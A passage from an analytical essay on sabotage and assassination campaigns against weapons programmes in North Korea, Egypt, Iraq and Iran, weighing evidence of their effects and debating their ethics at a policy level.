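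The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hand of U.S. leaves N. Korea's missile program shaken* compares this with a normal failure rate of 5 to 10 per cent for developmental test flights. If each Musudan had an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, at least seven failures in eight launches would occur less than once in a million such series. But Lewis (2017), in *Is the US Really Blowing Up North Korea's Missiles?*, says that nine of the first ten launches of Redstone, an early American rocket that later became very reliable, also failed. If each Musudan had a 90 per cent chance of failing, a record this bad would occur about four times in five. The result depends almost entirely on which rockets one chooses for comparison. The launches also weren't independent, because an uncorrected fault could destroy several missiles in a row.

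The newspaper also argues that countries usually have fewer failures as their engineers gain experience, whereas North Korea's missiles were reliable for decades and then began to fail after Obama's order. Lewis counts 66 North Korean missile launches from the start of 2014, of which 51 succeeded. Twelve of the 15 failures involved four new types of missile, while the older Scud and Nodong missiles generally kept working. North Korea's record therefore got worse mainly because it was testing new designs. The Musudan had not flown before 2016, so it has no earlier record to compare with its failures after the order.

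The concentration of failures in new missiles is weak evidence of sabotage, because one would expect the same pattern without any interference. It doesn't rule out sabotage, since an attacker with limited access would probably also choose the newest and most threatening missiles.

### Ordinary reasons for the failures

North Korea was testing the Musudan missile far too quickly. *Three (or Four) Strikes for the Musudan?* (2016), from 38 North, a research group that studies the country, explains that engineers need at least several months to find and fix the cause of a failed launch, but North Korea tried again within two weeks of its first failure. Under political pressure, the United States made a similar mistake with the Vanguard rocket, launching it six times at roughly monthly intervals and succeeding only once. Lowy Institute's *North Korea's missile tests keep failing* agrees that North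 Korea's launches left too little time for a normal investigation, which can ground a rocket for six months or more.

The design may also have been faulty. North Korean engineers had lengthened the R-27's fuel tanks by two or three metres to increase its range. 38 North's *North Korea’s Musudan Missile* (2016) found in a computer simulation that this made the missile less stable, because the point where air forces act on it moved forward more than its centre of gravity did. The North Koreans seem to have reached the same conclusion, since by June they had added fins at the rear. One of the two missiles launched that month flew successfully. 38 North's *A Partial Success for the Musudan* (2016) describes the fins as a hurried fix based on a good guess. One success is weak evidence, but it suggests that poor stability caused at least some of the spring failures.

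It is also hard to see how the missiles could have been hacked. Schiller and Hayes (2017), in *Could Cyber Attacks Defeat North Korean Missile Tests?*, point out that the Scud's guidance system is mechanical and has no software to hack. The Musudan may have inherited similar technology from the R-27. Even if it had a modern guidance computer, the Americans would have needed to know its software and find a way to alter it, in a country that had known about Stuxnet for years.

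This is a strong argument against malware in the guidance system, but it doesn't rule out every kind of sabotage. A weak valve or a bad weld could destroy a missile, and North Korea imported some of its parts. John Schilling, a missile specialist, told reporters that he had seen nothing pointing specifically to cyberattacks but thought imported parts and supplies would be an easier target. South Korean officials blamed one of the October explosions on defects in the fuel conduits, according to a Yonhap report quoted in ROK Drop's *Musudan Launcher Damaged In Failed Missile Test*. Careless manufacturing or sabotage could have caused such defects.

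Even the Americans running the programme could hardly ever tell whether they had caused a particular launch failure, partly because the wreckage usually fell into the sea, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reports. Confident statements by other people are therefore weak evidence. CNN's *Could the US take out North Korea’s missiles before launch?* (2017) quotes Malcolm Rifkind, a former British foreign secretary, on "a very strong belief" that American cyber methods had stopped several tests, but this was an opinion. The United States probably tried to interfere and may have ruined some launches, but haste and an untested design are enough to explain most of the failures.

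### Kim Jong-un's reported spy hunt

The model implies that if North Korea suspected sabotage, its failures should have discouraged it less. According to reports in October 2016, Kim Jong-un had ordered an investigation into whether American and South Korean spies were responsible. Most of the details come from North Korea Intellectuals Solidarity, a group of defectors in Seoul. NK News' *Kim Jong Un to investigate espionage linked to failed missile launch* (2016) notes that the group cited a single unnamed source.

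According to IBTimes UK's *North Korea's Kim Jong-un orders probe into two recent missile launch failures*, the group said that the state security minister would lead a team of 60 investigators, starting on 1 November. The authorities had banned people involved in the launches from travelling and confiscated their phones. The investigators suspected that spies had tampered with imported parts, and NK News mentions integrated circuits. These details are plausible, but nobody has confirmed them independently.

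An investigation on this scale could have delayed the programme by taking engineers away from their work and making them afraid to report mistakes. But Kim would have been looking for traitors, not giving up on his scientists. Vićić and colleagues add that he celebrated his missile scientists in public, built luxury apartments for them and gave one a piggyback ride. They see this as consistent with their model, in contrast to the dismissals in Iran, but don't say whether these honours came before or after the missiles started to work. Kim may also have wanted a long-range nuclear missile so much that he would have persisted despite failures even if he had never suspected sabotage.

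Schiller and Hayes suggest that somebody may have leaked the story to The New York Times partly to spread paranoia and provoke purges in the missile programme. If so, the leak would have undermined the aim of making North Korea doubt its engineers, because it gave Kim reason to think their failures might not be their fault. It could still have delayed the programme if he responded by removing people he needed. The newspaper reported that he had executed senior security officials in the week before the story appeared, but it didn't establish a connection to the missile tests.

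### Success with different engines

The investigation, if it took place, didn't stop the launches for long. On 14 May 2017 North Korea successfully tested the Hwasong-12. According to 38 North's *North Korea's New Hwasong-12 Missile* (2017), this missile did not use the R-27 engine. The intercontinental Hwasong-14 first flew in July. The missile analyst Michael Elleman attributes both successes to a powerful engine that North Korea had obtained abroad. He adds that no other country had moved from medium-range to intercontinental missiles so quickly.

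North Korea was also developing solid-fuel missiles, which don't need the Musudan's liquid-fuel engine. 38 North's *A Paradigm Shift in North Korea’s Ballistic Missile Development?* (2017) suggests that the Musudan's repeated failures exposed that engine's limitations. If sabotage caused some of those failures, it may have encouraged North Korea to adopt better technology sooner.

North Korea flew the Hwasong-14, an intercontinental missile, only four months after The New York Times reported the claim that sabotage had delayed the programme by several years. If the delay had been even two years, North Korea could otherwise have tested such a missile by mid-2015, before it had flown a Musudan. That seems unlikely, although earlier tampering with parts might have slowed the work before flight tests began. A delay of some months in 2016 is more believable, and rushed testing could have caused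 much of it.

North Korea's switch to other engines also shows a limitation of the model, in which the target can only continue or give up. A government that loses confidence in one design can try another without ever finding out whether sabotage or bad engineering made the first one fail.

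## Killing and intimidating scientists

North Korea could replace an engine that kept failing with a better one, but the people who understand a weapon may be harder to replace, which is the main argument for killing them or frightening them away. In Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*, two political scientists count nearly 100 cases between 1944 and 2025 in which a state captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to keep a rival from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. At least four states have targeted scientists in nine national nuclear programmes. The researchers doubt that this works well.

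### When losing a scientist causes a delay

Killing a scientist removes knowledge from a programme only if few colleagues share it and nobody has written it down or taught it. If an attacker has an even chance of killing each specialist on a list, a skill that only one of them has is 50 per cent likely to disappear. The chance falls to 12.5 per cent if three of them have it, and to below 2 per cent if six do. Spreading the killings over several years lowers the chance further, because the programme has time to train replacements.

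Fear can drive scientists out of a programme even when few are killed, but only if they are free to leave and expect to be safer afterwards. Foreign contractors can usually go home, but a government can press its own citizens to stay. In an article summarised in CISAC's *Hecker & Milani*, Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, and the historian Abbas Milani point out that Iranian nuclear scientists have also faced intimidation and prison from their own government.

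Protecting scientists also takes time, because they may have to move house, travel with guards and stop discussing problems with colleagues elsewhere. The delay is small if they can work normally inside a guarded site, and much larger if the project depends on people scattered across universities.

The attacker also has to choose the right people. Tobey (2020), who served on the US National Security Council under three presidents, points out that past contributions are a poor guide, because the attacker needs to know whose skills will solve the programme's next problem. Seniority doesn't help much either, because once a programme starts manufacturing, its engineers and technicians may matter more than its famous physicists.

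The wartime plot against Heisenberg shows how hard it is to judge a scientist's importance to a weapons programme. In 1942 the physicists Victor Weisskopf and Hans Bethe suggested kidnapping him in Switzerland. When he lectured in Zurich in December 1944, American intelligence sent an agent, Moe Berg, to listen. Berg carried a pistol and had orders to put Heisenberg out of action if he gave any sign that a German bomb was nearly ready. Heisenberg gave no such sign, and Berg didn't shoot. Killing him could hardly have delayed a bomb, since Germany had decided more than two years earlier not to build one during the war. Few foreign scientists can have been easier for the Allies to assess, as several people on the American project had studied or worked with him, but Tobey writes that they tended to overestimate his role.

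### Israel's campaign against German engineers in Egypt

Egypt's missile programme in the early 1960s was a much more promising target, because it depended on the knowledge of a small group of foreigners. The Jerusalem Post's *An atmosphere of near panic*, an extract from Ronen Bergman's history of Israeli assassinations, describes how veterans of Germany's wartime rocket programme offered Egypt their services in 1959. Their leaders, including Wolfgang Pilz and Paul Goercke, moved there in late 1961 and recruited about 35 more German scientists and technicians.

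In July 1962 Egypt paraded its new missiles through Cairo. Mossad had dismissed earlier reports of the project as bravado. In August its agents photographed an order in which Pilz listed the materials for 900 missiles, and Israeli experts feared that Egypt would arm them with radioactive or chemical warheads. The Israelis also learned that the guidance systems barely worked, so Egypt couldn't begin mass production without German help. Isser Harel, the head of Mossad, decided to kidnap or kill the German scientists.

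Oren (2022), in *Stopping the Development of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, draws on a 184-page history of the campaign best known as Operation Damocles, which Mossad called Operation Vitamin. Mossad's research department commissioned the history and kept it secret for four decades. Its author, writing in 1982, concluded that Israel may have exaggerated the affair, since most of the Germans were engineers and technicians, not leading scientists.

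Heinz Krug, who ran the project's purchasing company in Munich, disappeared in September 1962. According to Bergman, an agent posing as an Egyptian official's assistant lured him to a house where other agents were waiting. They took him to France, then flew him to Israel under heavy sedation. After months of interrogation he offered to return to Munich as a Mossad agent, but Harel thought this too risky and had him shot. Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Damocles* gives another version, in which Otto Skorzeny, a former SS officer working for Mossad, killed him near Munich. Bergman's account is more convincing because he quotes a Mossad report on the interrogation.

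In November two parcel bombs addressed to Pilz's office maimed his secretary and killed five Egyptian workers. In February 1963 Hans Kleinwachter, an electronics expert, escaped an ambush. Some accounts also mention a shot fired at an electronics professor in the German town of Lörrach, which may have been the same attack. The Los Angeles Times article *Shamir Ran Mossad Hit Squad, Paper Says* cites an Israeli newspaper report that Yitzhak Shamir, a future prime minister, directed the responsible unit from Paris. After six months, the campaign had killed the project's purchasing agent and five Egyptians but none of the leading missile designers.

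#### The arrests in Basel

The campaign became public after 2 March 1963, when Swiss authorities arrested Joseph Ben-Gal, an Israeli, and Otto Joklik, an Austrian who had worked on the Egyptian project. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Swiss Prosecutor Issues Charges Against Detained Israeli Agents* reported that they were charged with trying to coerce Goercke's daughter, Heidi, into persuading her father to leave Egypt. She had reportedly set a trap for them.

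At the trial, Ben-Gal's lawyer argued that his client had only warned that Goercke might one day be tried as a war criminal. The lawyer also claimed that the family already wanted Goercke to come home, according to Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Swiss Court Verdict Results in Immediate Release of Israeli Agents*. The court convicted both men but backdated their two-month sentences to the day of the arrests, so they went free at once. Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Swiss Court Throws Spotlight on Nasser Threat to Destroy Israel* reports that the presiding judge called Ben-Gal "an upright and honorable man".

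The political damage was more serious than the sentence. David Ben-Gurion, Israel's prime minister, had worked hard to befriend West Germany, whose reparations supported the Israeli economy. German contacts were also secretly helping to pay for Israel's nuclear reactor at Dimona. Harel, strongly anti-German, leaked stories to the press that undermined Ben-Gurion's policy towards West Germany. The two men clashed, Harel had to resign within weeks of the arrests, and Ben-Gurion stopped the attacks.

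Israel Hayom's *Declassified 1960s documents point to Israeli-German crisis* describes a diplomatic crisis between Israel and West Germany. Mossad caused only part of it, since Israel was already angry that West Germany let its citizens work on Egyptian weapons. Reparations and West Germany's secret arms supplies to Israel continued despite the dispute. Austria had a similar dispute with Israel because Austrians were helping Egypt build military aircraft. According to *Agenten Wissenschaftler und Todesstrahle* (2016), the Austrian government stayed passive, as West Germany's did, and showed little understanding for the Israeli position.

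#### Which pressure ended the programme?

The Germans had largely left Egypt by the end of 1963. The missile programme had stalled by 1967, and Egypt turned to the Soviet Union for Scuds. Mossad's historians weren't certain that the campaign had been worth it, and Oren considers the campaign's part in the programme's failure "far from clear".

Egypt's missiles had a guidance problem before the attacks began. Even if the engineers had all stayed, they would have had to solve it for the missiles to be of much military use. But Egypt had no prospect of solving it without them, so their departure probably made a struggling programme hopeless.

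The bombs and threats gave the engineers an obvious reason to leave Egypt, but Mossad also arranged offers of work in Germany. These offers addressed the reason they had gone to Egypt. Bergman writes that the group's leaders had felt underemployed in postwar Germany, and Egypt gave its foreign specialists huge salaries and luxurious housing. Without a good job waiting in Germany, a frightened engineer might have stayed and asked for more guards. The offers therefore probably did at least as much as the violence to make the engineers leave, though fear may have made the offers more attractive. Oren gives no figures for how many engineers accepted, so the relative effect of the offers and the violence remains uncertain.

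The arrests may have helped Israel by accident, because they drew international attention to the Germans' work and made it more embarrassing for the West German government to tolerate. Israel could have caused much of that embarrassment without sending bombs.

The campaign was also very expensive. Harel sent surveillance teams, burglars and gunmen across Western Europe, and gave lower priority to spying on Egypt, Syria and Jordan. His agents photographed 30,000 pages of documents within several weeks, more than Mossad's analysts could easily handle. Finding work for a few dozen engineers would probably not have cost more.

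### Iraq's scientists and suppliers

On 14 June 1980 somebody beat Yahia El-Meshad, who led Iraq's nuclear programme, to death in a Paris hotel room. Tobey writes that nobody identified the killer. That year, according to Georgia Tech, Mossad allegedly bombed the Italian engineer Mario Fiorelli's home and his firm, SNIA Techint, to warn Europeans against working on the programme.

Frightening the Italians could have mattered more than killing El-Meshad, the programme's leader, because Iraq was relying on Italy for the plant that would separate its plutonium. But the reactor was nearly ready when Israel bombed it a year after his death. The earlier attacks may have caused delays elsewhere in the programme, but none large enough to persuade Israel that an air strike was unnecessary.

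Tobey also includes Gerald Bull, a Canadian expert in long-range artillery who reportedly advised both Iran and Iraq. A gunman killed him outside his Brussels apartment in 1990 and left $20,000 in his pocket, so robbery was probably not the motive. A project that depends on one outsider's expertise is especially vulnerable to an assassination, but Tobey does not estimate what either country lost from Bull's death.

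### The killings in Iran from 2010 to 2020

Iran's scientists were harder to drive away than Egypt's because they were working in their own country. Many also taught at its universities, so the government could replace them with their former students.

| Date | Target | Occupation | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2010 | Masoud Ali-Mohammadi | Physics professor | Remotely controlled bomb on a motorbike |
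| 29 November 2010 | Majid Shahriari | Nuclear engineer | Similar bomb |
| 29 November 2010 | Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani (survived) | Nuclear physicist | Separate bomb |
| 23 July 2011 | Darioush Rezaeinejad | Electrical engineer | Shot by two gunmen |
| January 2012 | Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan | Chemical engineer | Rush-hour attack on his car |
| November 2020 | Mohsen Fakhrizadeh | Leader of the nuclear weapons effort | Remotely operated machine gun |

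Other counts are higher. The Georgia Tech researchers count ten Iranian nuclear scientists killed between 2007 and June 2025, but don't list them. One doubtful case is Ardeshir Hosseinpour, who reportedly died of gas poisoning in January 2007. The National Interest's *How Israel Tried to Destroy Iran's Nuclear Program* reports that some publications blamed Mossad, while sources in Mossad denied it. His sister later said that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had killed him for refusing to work on the programme.

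Israel has neither confirmed nor denied a role in the killings from 2010 to 2020, according to Law in Action's *How to Kill Scientists and Get Away with It*. *Science Under the Gun* (Garren, 2016) repeats news reports that the United States and Israel worked with the Mujahideen-e-Khalq, an exiled Iranian opposition group. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, has denied any American connection and called the killings illegal.

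The attacks were beginning to look like a campaign when Physics Today's *Three national newspapers spotlight killings of Iranian nuclear scientists* appeared in 2012, but they then stopped for almost nine years. The National Interest's *Israel Tried to 'Eliminate' Iran's Nuclear Program By Killing Scientists* mentions suggestions that further killings had become too risky and that the remaining targets were too well guarded. If so, protecting the scientists hindered the attackers as well as burdening Iran.

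#### How much did Iran lose?

Tobey argues that a nuclear weapons programme involves "hundreds of key people", so killing a few can delay but not halt it. He finds it hard to imagine a country with enough scientists to attempt a bomb but too few to continue after losing several. Responsible Statecraft (2020) adds that Iran's well-funded universities with links to the armed forces kept supplying new staff. The Revolutionary Guards pay for large numbers of students at one of these universities every year.

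The Institute for Science and International Security thinks the killings of 2025 did serious harm. But its *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* judges that the isolated attacks before 2025 disrupted work in the short term and that Iran could manage the losses.

The growth in Iran's uranium stock during these years is only weak evidence that the killings failed. Ali-Mohammadi, Shahriari and Fakhrizadeh had worked on the weapon itself, so losing them needn't have slowed enrichment. But as with Stuxnet, the net delay to a bomb may have been zero, because Iran may not have been about to use the skills it lost.

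#### The cost to inspection and diplomacy

Tobey's other objection is that killing scientists makes a programme harder to monitor. Inspectors need to know who works on what and to interview them, and a government can refuse by arguing that publicity would put the scientists in danger. In September 2011 Abbasi-Davani, who had recovered from the bombing and become head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, complained that international sanctions lists had published the scientists' names and demanded that the International Atomic Energy Agency "clear its name". Later that year, the Associated Press reported that Iran had identified Asghar Hashemitabar, a detonation specialist, to the agency but would not let inspectors question him. Iran had other reasons to keep a detonation specialist away from inspectors, but the killings made its refusal easier to justify.

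The attack also failed to remove Abbasi-Davani from the programme. He became Iran's nuclear chief, with a personal grievance against the foreign governments he had to deal with.

Tobey expected the deaths to harden Iran's position in negotiations. Hecker and Milani argue that attacking scientists makes it harder to reduce nuclear danger, which depends on scientists from different countries working together. According to Responsible Statecraft, the most lasting effect is the alienation of ordinary Iranians. These fears are reasonable, but resentment didn't prevent the 2015 nuclear agreement, reached three and a half years after Ahmadi Roshan's death. Iran may have compromised despite the killings, and might have done so sooner without them.

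#### Fakhrizadeh

Fakhrizadeh was by far the most senior of those killed. He had led the Amad Plan, Iran's organised nuclear weapons programme until 2003, and then its successor. But by 2020 his experience was probably less important to Iran's nuclear work than his reputation suggested. The Washington Post reported that his death would have little effect on the current programme, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Four ways the killing of Iran’s nuclear scientist will undercut US national security* (2020) quotes an assessment that calling his death a devastating blow "is nonsense".

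The attackers may have wanted to make diplomacy harder rather than to delay the programme. An article from the American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank, links the timing to Joe Biden's election, because Israeli officials feared that he would rejoin the nuclear agreement. If so, Iran's parliament soon furthered the attackers' aim by passing a law to expand enrichment and restrict inspections.

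### The open attacks of June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran and killed many of its nuclear scientists at almost the same moment, so that the others couldn't go into hiding. Law in Action reports that a drone killed another scientist a week later in a supposed safe house in Tehran. Israel announced these attacks and explained their purpose, so they were not covert, but they are still the best test of whether killing scientists can work because Israel had never before killed so many at once.

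Early estimates put the number killed at 14 or more. The Institute for Science and International Security later identified 19 people, including 11 named by Israel's armed forces. All 11 had worked for or with SPND, the military research organisation that took over the Amad Plan's work, and nine had taken part in the Amad Plan. Six were experts in explosives or their detonation, and four specialised in neutron initiators, which start a bomb's chain reaction.

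The institute found no evidence connecting the other eight to either organisation. One was the wife of a scientist on the Israeli list, and another was an artificial intelligence researcher who may have died only because a building opposite his home exploded. Counting all 19 as losses to the weapons programme would therefore exaggerate the damage.

#### Can Iran replace them?

Iranian officials disagreed about how easily they could replace the dead. One said that hundreds of scientists were ready to take over. The president of Shahid Beheshti University, which had lost five professors, said that restoring the lost expertise would take time. This admission is more informative, because officials could be expected to boast after such an attack.

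The institute argues that 2025 was different because Israel attacked the people, their records and their potential successors together. Israel bombed laboratories and destroyed a copy of the programme's archive. It also threatened other scientists on social media and offered rewards to informants. The institute thinks that, because the project was so secretive, probably only a few people knew how the latest components were supposed to fit together. Anyone who tries to rebuild the programme will have less experience to draw on and will have to wonder whether a colleague is an informant.

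This is the strongest case anyone has made for killing scientists, but much of it is inference. The 11 men were about 60 on average. That supports the claim that they had rare experience of the Amad Plan, but it also means most had spent decades passing on what they knew. Ten held university posts, and Abbasi-Davani alone had supervised many graduate theses. University teaching wouldn't have covered a weapon's secret details, but it gave Iran a supply of people who could learn them.

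The programme's leaders had also prepared for the loss of staff. In meetings in 2003, when they were reducing and hiding the Amad Plan, Mohammad Mahdi Tehranchi urged colleagues to document all past work, and Ali-Mohammadi wanted them to "gather and document all the records". Israel stole much of that archive in 2018 and destroyed a copy in 2025, but Iran may have other copies.

The most important unknown for outsiders is how many specialists survived. Losing four experts in neutron initiators would harm a programme that had five far more than one that had thirty. The Georgia Tech researchers think thousands of scientists may remain in Iran, though most presumably know little about bomb design.

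Iran probably lost more expertise in the attacks of 2025 than in all the earlier killings together, and the loss might add many months to an attempt to build a weapon. Nobody has published a good estimate. Israel also damaged the laboratories and equipment that replacement scientists would need, so even a long delay wouldn't show how much the deaths contributed.

### Whether scientists may be targets

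Hecker and Milani consider all threats against scientists morally indefensible because they violate the free exchange of ideas on which science depends. This objection is more persuasive for open research than for secret work on a bomb, because scientists doing secret work have already given up that exchange.

Tobey's objection applies to weapon designers too. He distinguishes them from terrorists because they pose no immediate threat of violence and presumably obey their own country's laws. Unless that country is at war, they are not obviously legitimate military targets. He warns that the world would be more dangerous if every state felt entitled to kill foreigners who improve their own country's weapons, which would include the scientists at Los Alamos and Dimona.

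Defenders of these killings appeal to self-defence. They can argue that a state that fears nuclear destruction shouldn't have to wait until the bomb is finished, and that killing a few designers would do much less harm than a war. They can also compare the designers with workers in an arms factory, whom many writers on the ethics of war accept as targets while they are at work. But that comparison assumes a war, and there wasn't one when bombers attacked Iranian professors in 2010. It also does little to justify attacks on people's homes. Abbasi-Davani died in the building where Tehranchi lived, and the strikes of June 2025 killed many of the scientists' relatives.

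The self-defence argument for killing scientists also depends on whether the killings work. If a programme can replace the scientists within months, killing them does little to protect anyone and is hard to justify as necessary. An attacker who hopes only for a delay needs some reason to think the extra time will prevent a bomb.

Tobey expects leaders who fear annihilation to ignore legal and moral doubts. He argues that a prudent state would consider such killings only if it had solid evidence that a hostile power it couldn't deter had a secret weapons programme, and there was no credible chance of a diplomatic solution. The last condition is hard to meet. In Egypt the engineers could be offered other jobs, and Iran signed a nuclear agreement within four years of the killings that were meant to buy time.

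## Repair, hardening and concealment

A government that loses machines or specialists to an attack can switch on spare machines, replace the broken ones with a better model, spread the work over several sites, move it under a mountain, or stop telling inspectors what it has. Spare machines shorten the setback, and better ones can leave the programme further ahead than it would have been without the attack. Tunnelling takes time and money at first but makes the next attack harder. Shutting out inspectors deprives outsiders of the figures that would show whether the programme is late, though it doesn't speed up the work.

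Sanctions, abandoned agreements and open bombing can provoke the same responses as sabotage. In Iran they all overlapped, so it is hard to tell which of them caused a given response. Iraq in 1981 is an easier case to start with, because its government was reacting largely to one air raid.

### Iraq after Osirak

Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor in June 1981, two years after saboteurs had damaged its cores in France. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* judges the raid successful by Israel's own justification, because it wrecked the reactor and other facilities at the site, but says the raid could count as a strategic failure if the aim was lasting security.

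*Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (The Independent, 2021) describes a State Department intelligence assessment dated 17 August 1981, ten weeks after the raid. The assessment concluded that the raid had set Iraq back "temporarily" by limiting its access to material and technical help, but might have strengthened its interest in nuclear weapons. A decade later, inspectors who entered Iraq after the Gulf War were shocked by how much it had hidden.

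*Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer's 2011 history based on new Iraqi sources, makes the most detailed case against the raid. She concludes that the attack set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. It also forced Iraq to turn to uranium enrichment, a harder and slower technical route. According to USC Dornsife, she interviewed several of the scientists and described their efforts before the raid as "both directionless and disorganized". Ten years after the raid, despite gross inefficiencies, Iraq was on the verge of being able to build a weapon.

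The new programme was large, though its exact size is uncertain. The web page *Operation Opera* quotes a participant who said that Iraq had invested $400 million before the raid, and that afterwards "we became 7,000 with a $10 billion investment". +972 Magazine's *Don't believe Bibi* quotes the journalist Bob Woodward, who gives a figure of 5,000 people. Neither figure comes with payroll or budget records. Comparing the $10 billion with the earlier $400 million probably exaggerates how much Iraq increased its effort, because the larger sum seems to cover a whole secret industry and some of the extra money paid for the harder route.

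#### Did the raid buy a decade?

Defenders of the raid can point out that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in January 1991. According to Woodward, Israeli intelligence believed that the raid had ended the programme.

This argument treats all the time that passed after the raid as net delay. If Iraq would otherwise have had a weapon by 1986, the raid delayed it by at least four or five years. If the unfocused programme would have taken until 2000, the raid brought an Iraqi bomb closer, and only the Gulf War prevented Iraq from building one.

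The later date seems closer to the truth. Braut-Hegghammer writes in the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* that Iraq wanted Osirak for the experience it would need if it later acquired a more suitable reactor outside safeguards, and didn't intend to make plutonium for weapons there. France had also promised to shut Osirak down if it detected military use, so to make plutonium for weapons Iraq would have had to defy its only supplier or build a second reactor. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* notes her finding that political support for a weapon was "inconsistent at best" before the raid.

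The raid may still have had some benefit. Without it, Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, might have decided to build a bomb for other reasons, perhaps because of his war with Iran, and he would then have had a working reactor and people trained to run it. The raid probably set Iraq back a few years on the plutonium route but sped up its progress overall, though that judgement relies heavily on what Iraqi scientists remembered decades later.

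Iraq's response may also be better evidence about open attacks than about sabotage. After the bombing at La Seyne-sur-Mer and the killing of Yahia El-Meshad, Iraq waited for France to repair the cores and did not make the programme secret. The air raid destroyed the reactor, and Iraq couldn't plausibly expect a replacement to survive. According to The Independent, the raid and the war with Iran together ended Iraq's work with European nuclear firms, so the raid was not the only cause of Iraq's response.

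### Attacks on other programmes

Iraq might be an exception, but there are few cases to compare it with. Braut-Hegghammer counts only three limited attacks on nuclear infrastructure: the operations at Vemork, the raid on Osirak and Israel's 2007 bombing of a suspected reactor in Syria. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* finds that states have targeted nuclear facilities more than a dozen times since 1941. This total is larger because it includes attacks during wider wars.

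Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect depends on how advanced the programme is. A state with little nuclear infrastructure may decide that rebuilding costs too much, and may struggle to find another supplier. A state that is close to producing its own fissile material may or may not rebuild, because rebuilding is expensive but the attack gives it a new reason to want a deterrent. A state that can already produce the material has the knowledge to rebuild quickly and powerful organisations that want to. She warned in 2011 that an attack on Iran, which was in this last group, could lead it to acquire a weapon sooner.

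She presents this as a hypothesis, and three cases are only a weak test of it. Before the first raid on Vemork, Germany had already decided not to build a bomb. Syria fell into civil war four years after its reactor was destroyed, so it is impossible to know whether it would have tried again.

The choice of targets complicates any comparison. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps studied every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear facilities. They found that states are more likely to attack when they expect the other side to use nuclear weapons or otherwise behave aggressively. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation doesn't seem to deter them.

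If attackers choose the governments they fear most, those governments may well have pursued a bomb harder than others even if nobody had bombed them. Simply comparing attacked and unattacked programmes would then make attacks look more counterproductive than they are. The same problem affects sabotage. Iran's programme has suffered more sabotage than any other country's and has grown a great deal, but that growth was also the reason for the sabotage.

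### Natanz and Karaj in 2020 and 2021

Between July 2020 and June 2021, a period without open war, Iran suffered three major acts of suspected sabotage. The 2015 nuclear agreement was already failing. The United States had left it and restored sanctions in 2018, and Iran had begun to exceed its enrichment limits in 2019. Some of the expansion that followed the attacks would therefore have happened without them.

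| Date | Event | Capacity lost | Time to recover | Inspection lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Explosion at Natanz | Workshop for assembling advanced centrifuges | Unknown; the underground replacement was unfinished six years later | No access to the replacement site |
| December 2020 | New law on the nuclear programme | None | Not applicable | Short-notice inspections, from February 2021 |
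| April 2021 | Blast and blackout at Natanz | Possibly thousands of centrifuges | At least nine months, by an early intelligence estimate | None directly |
| June 2021 | Attack on a workshop at Karaj | Production of centrifuge parts | About two months | Cameras at the workshop, for about six months |

#### The assembly workshop

After the explosion of July 2020 destroyed an above-ground building, Iran planned a new one underground. CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026) recounts that Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of the nuclear programme, announced work on a new assembly hall in the mountains near Natanz. Of all Iran's hardening measures, this is the one most clearly caused by sabotage, because the hall was to replace the destroyed building.

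The hall was still unfinished six years later, but Iran must have assembled centrifuges somewhere else in the meantime. In June 2025 the main plant at Natanz had 17,000 installed, according to The Indian Express' *The status of Iran's nuclear programme*, compared with the 5,060 allowed there under the 2015 agreement. Some of the additional machines were old IR-1s that Iran had removed under the agreement and stored, but it had also kept producing newer types. Iran may have lost several months' output of advanced centrifuges because of the explosion, though there is no public count of assembled machines from which to calculate the loss.

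#### The December law

A few days after the killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the country to enrich uranium to 20 per cent and reduce inspectors' access unless other countries lifted sanctions. Iran began enriching to 20 per cent in January 2021. The next month it ended the short-notice inspections it had accepted under the 2015 agreement. Some cameras kept recording, but Iran withheld the footage.

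The law passed soon after the killing, but members of parliament had already drafted the bill, and its deadlines concerned the lifting of sanctions that would not have existed without the American exit. The killing therefore helps explain the law's timing more than its contents. It probably made the bill easier to pass and harder for the government, which opposed it, to resist.

#### The blackout and 60 per cent

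The blast of April 2021 cut power to the main enrichment hall at Natanz. A senior member of the Iranian parliament said several thousand centrifuges had been damaged or destroyed, and intelligence officials told The New York Times that restoring production could take at least nine months. Neither source was neutral, and the officials made their estimate within hours of the blast.

Two days later Iran responded by announcing that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent, three times its previous highest level, and it began within the week. The attack had damaged Iran's capacity to make large amounts of low-enriched uranium, but Iran could quickly start enriching a small amount to 60 per cent because this needed relatively few centrifuges and a smaller, above-ground plant at Natanz was still running.

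A government with a stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent could threaten to build a bomb if it had one small secret enrichment hall, without first repairing a sabotaged hall of several thousand centrifuges. By the standard formula for separation work, such uranium has already had about 99 per cent of the work needed to reach weapon grade. A single cascade of modern centrifuges could enrich enough of it for one weapon in roughly a month.

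Sabotage was probably the immediate cause of Iran's decision to enrich uranium to 60 per cent. The December law had set a target of only 20 per cent, and President Hassan Rouhani presented the increase as a reply to the attack. Iran may also have wanted a stronger position in the ongoing nuclear talks.

Sabotage may have prompted Iran to start enriching uranium to 60 per cent in 2021, but it can hardly explain the size of the stock that Iran eventually built up. In June 2025, 50 months later, Iran held 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60 per cent, an average of less than 9 kg a month. The Indian Express reports that Iran produced 166.6 kg in the last quarter before the war, or more than 55 kg a month, six times the average rate. By then the 2015 agreement had collapsed and Iran had far more advanced centrifuges.

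#### The cameras at Karaj

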